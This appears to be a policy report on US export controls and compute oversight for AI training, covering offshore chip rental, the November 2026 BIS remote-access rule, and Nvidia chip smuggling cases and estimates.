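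An analyst can get very different chip counts from official records. BIS approved 879,000 chips for export. Because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, a count of exports could include the 600,000 chips in storage there. The number in use on the mainland may be well under 200,000. These figures exclude the less powerful graphics cards that Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of those.

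### Whether the omission of states is a failure

Defenders of compute thresholds can argue that leaving out states doesn't make the rules a failure, because lawmakers never meant them to bind states. New York's legislature has no power over the Chinese army and little over the Pentagon, and it wrote its law for companies that sell AI to the public. Ownership figures support this defence. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a rule that covered only companies would still cover most of the capacity for large training runs.

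The objection is that officials use reports not only to enforce duties but also to learn how many frontier models exist, who is training them and how fast other countries are advancing. Military and foreign state projects are the most likely to be missing from these reports. If officials receive no notification about a Chinese government model, they can't tell whether China has no such model or had no duty to report it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even if the US government doesn't intend to obstruct China's use of computing power, it cannot know how China is using it without some form of customer check.

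The defence is right that a threshold serves its legal purpose if the companies it covers obey it, but the objection is also right that a list of notifications is a poor guide to national capabilities. Officials can treat the list as a register of commercial models and estimate state capacity separately. Thresholds do now cover the most capable actors, which by known computing power are American companies. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at only 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest site. The objection would become much stronger if a government took over one of those companies' clusters for a classified project.

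### Tools that do not depend on a report

Export controls can limit the size of a rival's largest training run. US restrictions on chipmaking machines hold China's best manufacturer to about half of TSMC's transistor density. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. But controls at this level can't keep a state's largest training run below 10²⁶ FLOP, because the state can give one project a large share of a small national chip supply.

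Export controls also involve a trade-off between gathering information and limiting capability. A licensed sale gives Washington a record of the buyer, the site and the remote users, while a refusal encourages the buyer to use domestic chips that Washington has no record of. This is a reason to allow some licensed sales, but not very large ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A list of remote users is of little value compared with that much computing power, especially when US officials can't easily check the list.

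Intelligence agencies can look for a project even if no law covers it. Epoch AI used commercial satellite images to follow Horinger from land clearing in October 2023 to three working buildings in August 2026. The images couldn't show who was using the chips or what for. Finding that out takes human sources or intercepted communications. An agency that obtains such information will usually classify it, so it may reach a president but not the regulator who sets the threshold.

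Neither tool gives one government a right to be told about another's training runs. Only a treaty could do that, and its parties would need a way to verify each other's declarations.

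## Renting chips from providers in other countries

A company that cannot legally buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. For example, engineers in Beijing can send programs and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, then download the trained model. Until November 2026, US export controls covered the shipment of those chips but generally not their use from Beijing. Chinese developers could therefore train on hardware they could not import, and nobody had to report the training to the US government. A new licensing rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on 19 November, but it applies only to certain customers and doesn't cover chips inside the United States.

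### Why renting was not an export

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, such as goods, software and technical information. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar position on software. If someone abroad used a program on an American server but couldn't download it and received no code or licence key, no export had taken place, even though they received the results of the computation.

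That reasoning fits a control meant to keep equipment out of a country. The chip controls that began in October 2022 were also meant to limit the AI models that Chinese organisations could train. The chips' location hardly matters for that second aim, because the customer can download the finished model from anywhere.

Suppose a Chinese AI company wanted to train a model on 10,000 H100s in the Malaysian state of Johor in early 2024. If its Malaysian subsidiary bought the chips, the seller would have needed a US licence, because a November 2023 rule covered companies with Chinese parents wherever they operated. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to the Chinese company to train the same model, neither the sale nor the rental would have needed a licence.

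### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies began renting restricted chips soon after the first export controls. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the speech-recognition company iFlytek used cloud services and rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

Malaysia later became the best-known location. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US export policy in early 2025, one speaker estimated that Malaysia was adding three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. The speaker attributed much of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies, and thought Microsoft and Oracle had probably built some of the rest with ByteDance and similar clients in mind. These were the impressions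 of well-informed commentators, and the figure covers every kind of computing. Still, 1% of that capacity would power about 21,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ operations in four and a half months at 40% utilisation.

By November 2026, giant data centres from Johor to Senawang had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Parekh (2026) summarises in his newsletter *AI*. Parekh argues that the route was "legal by design" and that the US government had largely chosen the system the newspaper described. If he is right, most of these rentals were legal because the rules did not cover them, and better detection would not have stopped them.

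Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prompted US officials to review the question again in August 2026. The review alone doesn't show that Moonshot trained the model on rented chips. That month, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration was preparing a reduced version of an earlier worldwide chip rule and might show it to industry in September.

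These accounts show that the practice was large and fairly open. They don't give the size of any particular training run, because only the provider and its customer have the usage records.

### Attempts before November 2026

The Biden administration published the earlier worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers the country was in. It would also have controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

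Most countries, including Malaysia, were in the middle tier. Each had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, not counting chips that companies could receive under special authorisations. A quota indirectly limits offshore renting by restricting the supply of chips to local providers. But 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations on one training run in about two months, so the quota would not have kept a determined customer below the American reporting threshold.

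Chip companies and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. That decision left exporters unsure whether the older rule on Chinese subsidiaries still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the provisions that contained it. An exporter could have concluded that a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary no longer needed a licence.

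BIS answered that question a year after the decision, in guidance dated 31 May 2026. The guidance confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* sets out BIS's argument that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so a decision not to enforce that rule couldn't have suspended the requirement. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using chips they already had.

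The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies acquired through foreign subsidiaries but not chips owned by others, so it made renting from an independent provider relatively more attractive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import chips.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, as well as the movement of those items. Many people thought BIS lacked that power, which helped the bill pass.

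The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026). It had still not become law on 4 December 2026, when the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among the legislation still to come. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the House will have to pass a new bill.

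### The rule of November 2026

Without waiting for the new power, BIS issued an interim final rule that regulates renting through its existing controls on chips. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give covered customers access to a "significant volume" of computing power. A company also needs a licence to re-export the chips to such a data centre from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them to one within a country. The rule therefore controls shipments based on who is expected to rent the chips, but it still doesn't treat renting itself as an export.

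A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts, even if it rents chips in Norway. The data centre's location doesn't matter once the chips have left the United States. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

"Significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, counting only the capacity that a data centre provides to covered customers. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company is therefore below the limit.

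Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if their operator connects them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could have treated each building on a campus as a separate data centre with its own allowance.

It is less clear whether chips rented by different customers count together. In explaining the control, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Suppose four unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H100s at one site. Each firm is well below the limit, but their combined 1,200 chips are well above it. The word "aggregate" suggests that BIS would add them together. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation before the consultation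 closes on 19 January 2027.

An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores warning signs. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns any part of them, directly or indirectly. A server maker that sells to a new Malaysian company with no evident customers and a Chinese shareholder would therefore be unwise to ship without asking who will use the machines.

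If a data centre has no covered customers when it receives its chips but later starts serving such customers above the limit, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use. This applies even to an operator that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The rule also covers controlled chips built into foreign-made servers. US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exemption doesn't apply here.

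Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

The one exempt use is "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or posts to show. A covered customer can rent any amount of capacity for these systems. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is important for companies such as ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations.

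The second main control is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies regardless of the end customer, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. The exemption for companies with US headquarters depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It covers only the destination licence, so an American cloud company that planned to rent 5,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, to a Chinese developer would still need a licence under the remote-access control.

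The rule also tightens controls on contract chip manufacturing. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips made for designers it has not approved are restricted data-centre chips, and the factory has to rebut this presumption before it can ship them freely. Designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to rebut it. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to replace rented Nvidia chips with chips it designs itself and has made in a foreign factory.

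### What 12 million TPP can train

Comparing the limit with a training threshold means choosing a number format, a utilisation rate and a length of time. In 16-bit format, the limit corresponds to a peak speed of:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

That is the speed of about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. At 40% utilisation, either cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt and cost around $16 million to rent for the year at the March 2026 contract price.

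| Number format and utilisation | Operations in a year | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 16-bit, 60% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 257 days | 7.0 years |
| 8-bit, 40% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 8-bit, 60% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 days | 3.5 years |

A customer just below the limit could therefore cross the European threshold within a year if it used its chips efficiently or trained in 8-bit format, but it could not realistically cross the American threshold at a single data centre. In this respect the limit is much better than the cluster condition in Executive Order 14110, which required a peak speed 133 times as high.

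The limit is also better suited to large training runs than to the use of finished models. Training usually needs many chips on one fast network (thousands for a frontier developer), whereas the work of answering users' requests divides easily into small, independent jobs. A company could therefore serve a finished model from many separate data centres and stay below 12 million TPP at each, although their capacity would count together if the operator had linked them.

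Better algorithms will weaken the limit over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, in just over two years a 13-month run on about 758 H100s could produce a model as capable as one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models.

### Customers and chips outside the rule

The rule concerns China and other arms-embargoed countries, so it doesn't cover most of the world's potential customers. A British investor could rent 32,500 H100s in Finland for 90 days and perform 10²⁶ operations without a US licence for the remote access. If the investor kept the model private, the EU's AI Act probably wouldn't require a notification either. An Emirati or Indian government agency could also rent chips abroad without a US licence, because neither country is in Country Group D:5.

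The control doesn't clearly cover individuals, because it refers to entities and companies headquartered in a listed country, and a person has no headquarters. A Chinese billionaire who rented chips in their own name might fall outside it, although BIS could argue that the chips were for a company the billionaire controls. If the billionaire lived in Singapore and set up a laboratory there, the laboratory would be headquartered in Singapore and might have no parent company. The provider would have to investigate Chinese ownership as part of its checks, but ownership by an individual doesn't clearly meet the headquarters test.

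Chips that never leave the United States need no export licence. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer that rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia therefore faces fewer restrictions on the rental than one that rents them in Johor. Two measures that address this kind of access are not in force: the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate it, and the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, which would have required reports on it.

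US controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so chips from other countries are a smaller gap than they might seem. The November rule keeps the worldwide version of that provision. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American tools can be subject to US rules even if no American company designed it. But the controls have little practical effect on a Chinese provider that rents out Chinese chips, since it doesn't depend on BIS for its supply. The rule also doesn't cover chips too weak to need an export licence, however many a data centre has.

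The table applies the remote-access control to several rentals. It assumes that each provider has no other covered customers.

| Rental | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes |
| Its Singaporean subsidiary rents them in Norway | Yes, because the parent is Chinese |
| A Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia | No, as this is below the limit |
| A Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia for shopping recommendations | No, under the exemption |
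| A Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia | No, because the chips were never exported |
| A Chinese citizen rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia in their own name | Unclear |
| A British investor rents 10,000 H100s in Finland | No |

A covered customer can also rent less than the limit from each of several unrelated providers. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, but not across independent companies that don't know who one another's customers are.

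### The government's reasons and industry's objections

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to own advanced chips in Malaysia, so letting it rent the same chips without one made little sense. BIS adds that models trained on rented chips could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. The consistency argument is strong for the overseas data centres the rule covers, but it also undermines the decision to leave out data centres in the United States, since a model trained in Virginia would be just as useful to the Chinese army.

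BIS had said twice that cloud computing was not subject to its regulations, and companies invested in Southeast Asia on that understanding. Whatever legal status the rule gives earlier rentals, it would be hard to justify penalising companies for relying on BIS's published opinion unless they had also broken another rule, such as by acting as a front for a Chinese buyer. The 90-day period is a more reasonable way to handle existing contracts, though it is short for a business that finances its buildings over many years.

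The immediate disruption went well beyond Chinese customers. Nvidia reportedly told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, but not to Brazil, the fifth country (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, so some of the halt may be temporary. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

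Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who want fewer controls make a broader objection that restrictions push China to build its own chips sooner, and that it is better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, lets readers check part of this argument. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In one scenario, the US government strictly enforces the rules on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In the other, it lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies.

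| US computing power relative to that available to Chinese firms, 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| Access through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |

At any given rate of Chinese chip production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. Critics object that the controls themselves speed up production. If controls were the only reason China's production grew quickly rather than slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict controls would only have widened the lead before then. Rhodium estimates that strict controls would double the lead in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. The value of that temporary gain depends on whether the next few years are decisive for AI, which is the two camps' underlying disagreement. The estimates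 also combine remote access with smuggling and H200 sales, so they don't show how much the November rule would achieve on its own.

US authorities can demand usage records from US cloud companies, so renting through those companies gives the government an advantage that this comparison leaves out. But unless the companies are required to report those records, the United States would be giving up part of its lead for information it had no regular way of collecting.

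### Doubts about enforcement

The rule relies on providers to identify their customers. This is easy when a large Chinese company rents openly through a subsidiary, but much harder when the customer is a new company in a third country, with local directors and with investors behind several holding companies. Providers also have a financial incentive not to investigate closely. The knowledge standard makes deliberate ignorance risky, but to enforce it, officials have to discover the arrangement and then prove that the provider missed obvious signs.

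The exemption for recommender systems also requires verifying how customers use the chips, since the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. Power use and network traffic can help distinguish the two, but providers have long argued that they can't monitor what customers run. If BIS accepts a customer's own statement about its workload, the exemption could become the easiest way around the limit for any company with a real recommendation business.

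BIS also has limited power over a foreign operator that already has its chips. It can cut off future supplies, and it can put a company on the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before sending it controlled American goods. On 23 November it added the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six other businesses in Southeast Asia to the list, according to Rhodium Group. The threat of losing supplies works well against an operator that plans to expand or needs newer chips every few years, but less well against one that only wants to finish a profitable contract with the chips it has. The US government has therefore also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip supply.

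It is unclear how firmly BIS will apply a rule it did not write. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS staff will still have to decide on the licences and investigate violations. Rhodium expects a "muddled path" between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House prevent a full commitment to either. Officials could take such a path without changing the rule, since case-by-case review lets them approve many applications or very few.

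The first real evidence will come after 17 February 2027, when existing providers must have licences or stop serving covered customers above the limit. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running finished models overseas. Their largest training runs would then take place in China, where US officials can get the least information from cloud providers. These runs would use domestic chips, licensed imports or chips that reached China without permission.

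## Chips diverted through intermediaries

Diversion means moving export-controlled chips to a buyer or country that the US government hasn't authorised to receive them. Typically, a company with no obvious link to China buys the chips, declares that it will use them itself and then passes them on. Most rentals before November 2026 were probably lawful, but diversion is a crime, and those who do it falsify the records that officials rely on.

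If a sale record is false, an analyst who adds up sales by country will count the chips where the intermediary is based, perhaps Malaysia, and miss them in China. An official using the record to look for a large training run will start with the wrong company in the wrong country.

Diversion also gives a developer a reason to misreport its own hardware. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, made this point about DeepSeek in testimony to the House science committee. DeepSeek said it had trained its models only on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H100 was never legal to sell in China, so a company that admitted using it there would be confessing to a crime. Allen didn't show that DeepSeek had lied. But a regulator who checks declared training compute against declared hardware learns little if the developer has understated both.

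Wealthy Americans and Europeans have little reason to buy diverted chips, because they can buy the same chips legally. The main US prosecutions concern buyers in China.

### Which checks failed

Before a controlled chip reaches a foreign user, the seller should check the buyer, and the exporter should declare the chip and its destination. The seller or a government may later inspect the user's site.

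The seller's check failed in the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman. The Wire China reports that Hsu's company, Hao Global, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo called this a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Because domestic sales need no licence, no official had reviewed the buyer. The export declaration also failed as a check, because Hsu and others misdescribed the goods and their recipients, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

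Prosecutors in Florida allege that four people used a company called Janford Realtor to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never handled any real estate, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). One defendant allegedly supplied the chips through his own electronics business. If so, the seller's check on the buyer failed because the seller was part of the scheme.

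The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the original charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false records named that company as the end user. They allege that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

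The third check was the manufacturer's audit of the buyer in August 2025. By then the servers were allegedly already in China, and the defendants allegedly displayed thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They allegedly reused some of the replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

### Allegations, pleas and convictions

KEDT (2025) reported that Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney whose office prosecuted Hsu, described the case as the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty. Charges against others are allegations, and these pleas don't prove them. The court set sentencing for February 2026, when Hsu could receive up to ten years in prison.

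Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Super Micro has stressed that it is not a defendant (eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*).

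In March 2026, prosecutors also charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send Nvidia-based servers to China through a Thai company, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. In October, they charged Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. An FBI official alleged that the customer was the Chinese government, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came about two years after the last one.

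| Defendants | Status | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported |
| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in a related investigation | Charged, late 2025 | Nvidia chips, allegedly declared as generic computer parts |
| Four people linked to Janford Realtor | Indicted, November 2025 | 400 A100s allegedly exported; agents stopped 50 H200s and ten H100 computers |
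| Sun | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 | Servers in the alleged $2.5 billion scheme |
| Liaw, Chang and Shuwei Shao | Charged in March 2026 (Liaw and Chang) and December 2026 (Shao) | The same servers |
| Two Americans and a Hong Kong national | Indicted, March 2026 | Servers with Nvidia chips, allegedly destined for China via Thailand |
| Lui | Charged, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers |

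The chips in these cases could supply very different amounts of training compute. The 400 A100s in the Florida case would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation. Hsu's full order of 7,000 chips could do it in six weeks. If the $510 million of Super Micro servers contained H100s and sold at August 2026 prices, they held roughly 13,000 to 16,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in six to eight months.

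### The investigation of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that the US government put on the Entity List in November 2026, is a harder case because its business is renting out chips. A large stock of Nvidia chips in its data centres would be normal. Investigators therefore have to find out whether the chips it bought are still there.

The US government says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited the company with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later.

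Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could show whether chips are missing, as alleged, if the auditors test the machines as well as count them, but it wouldn't show what customers had trained on them.

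On 8 December 2026, prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Super Micro case by alleging that the defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others (US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). They also announced charges against Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company that they describe as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. Shao allegedly used his companies to hide who had really ordered the servers (ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026)). Megaspeed itself is not a defendant in the indictment.

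Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore is continuing its own investigation, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Malaysia is also investigating, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 7,300, slightly more than Hsu ordered.

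### How many chips have reached China

Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found, so researchers have tried to estimate the total number of diverted chips. About 8,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year under the assumptions used so far (16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation). Dividing an estimate by 8,000 gives the number of training runs of that size that the diverted chips could complete each year.

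Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist combined public evidence with a probabilistic model, which assigns a range of plausible values to each unknown quantity. They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). In the full paper (CNAS, 2025), they estimated that smuggled chips provided 1% to 40% of China's training capacity, with a median of 10%.

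Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million with 90% confidence. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison of Chinese and Malaysian customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the August 2026 price of an H100 server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 to 100,000 chips. Ars Technica's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) gives a smaller figure, $1 billion, for a shorter period. That would buy 25,000 to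 32,000 chips at the same price, or fewer if buyers paid a black-market premium.

| Estimate | Method | Period | Chips | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | Public evidence and a probabilistic model | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 | 1 to several dozen; median 17 |
| Ars Technica, July 2025 | Press reporting | After the 2025 controls | 25,000–32,000, from a value of $1 billion | 3–4 |
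| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Count of documented cases | To the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | About 37 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Estimate including undetected smuggling | To the end of 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 | 36–200; median 82 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade data | 2024–2025 | 80,000–100,000, from a value of $3.2 billion | 10–13 |

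The medians of the two broad estimates are closer than they look because CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch AI counted H100-equivalents over several years. One B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

These estimates all have weaknesses. The low end of Epoch AI's range is almost the same as its count of documented cases, and part of that count comes from charges that have not been tested in court. A missing chip may also have gone somewhere other than China. Customs offices sometimes record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, and the "servers" they record include machines without AI chips.

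The last column also overstates how much training is likely, because it assumes that owners use every chip for training and can assemble thousands of them in one place. Smuggled chips may be scattered among many small buyers, who are more likely to run finished models on them. But a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 32,500 H100s, about 5% of Epoch AI's median estimate. On all but the lowest of these estimates, diverted chips could support at least one training run above the American threshold every few months.

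### Enforcement

BIS's guidance lists warning signs that exporters must not ignore, including a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, a customer with little business history, and a freight company named as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added signs specific to AI chips, such as a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling.

Asking how the buyer will power the chips is a strong test for large orders. If the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case held H100s, running them would have taken roughly 90 to 110 megawatts, far more than a warehouse's supply. An electricity contract is also harder to fake than a statement of intended use. But warning signs help only if the person who sees them is willing to act. In both the Florida and Super Micro cases, prosecutors allege that people on the seller's side helped arrange the diversion.

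Inspections don't depend on the seller's honesty, but they require staff. As recently as 2024, BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer who visits a warehouse has to check that the machines work and are the ones the buyer ordered, which takes much longer than counting boxes. The 2026 licence requirement for five countries also gives BIS more applications to review. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion, and asks whether better enforcement of the existing rules would have been as effective.

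These investigations took years. Investigators may have kept the cases secret to identify more participants, and prosecutors needed evidence that would persuade a jury. Convictions may deter other smugglers, but a training run takes only months, so a government that relied on convictions to detect a run on diverted chips would find out too late.

The Entity List names companies individually, so its restrictions can also miss companies that a listed company owns. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it through 10 January 2027.

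Until then, Megaspeed's listing doesn't automatically apply to its subsidiaries. The gap is smaller for AI chips than for other goods, because companies with Chinese parents already need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, and so do most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia. The gap matters most when a listed company from outside China has a subsidiary in a country with no licence requirement. The Affiliates Rule wouldn't have stopped a sale to Janford Realtor even if it had been in force, because Janford belonged to two of the defendants and not to a listed company.

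### Is diversion small, and do controls make it worse?

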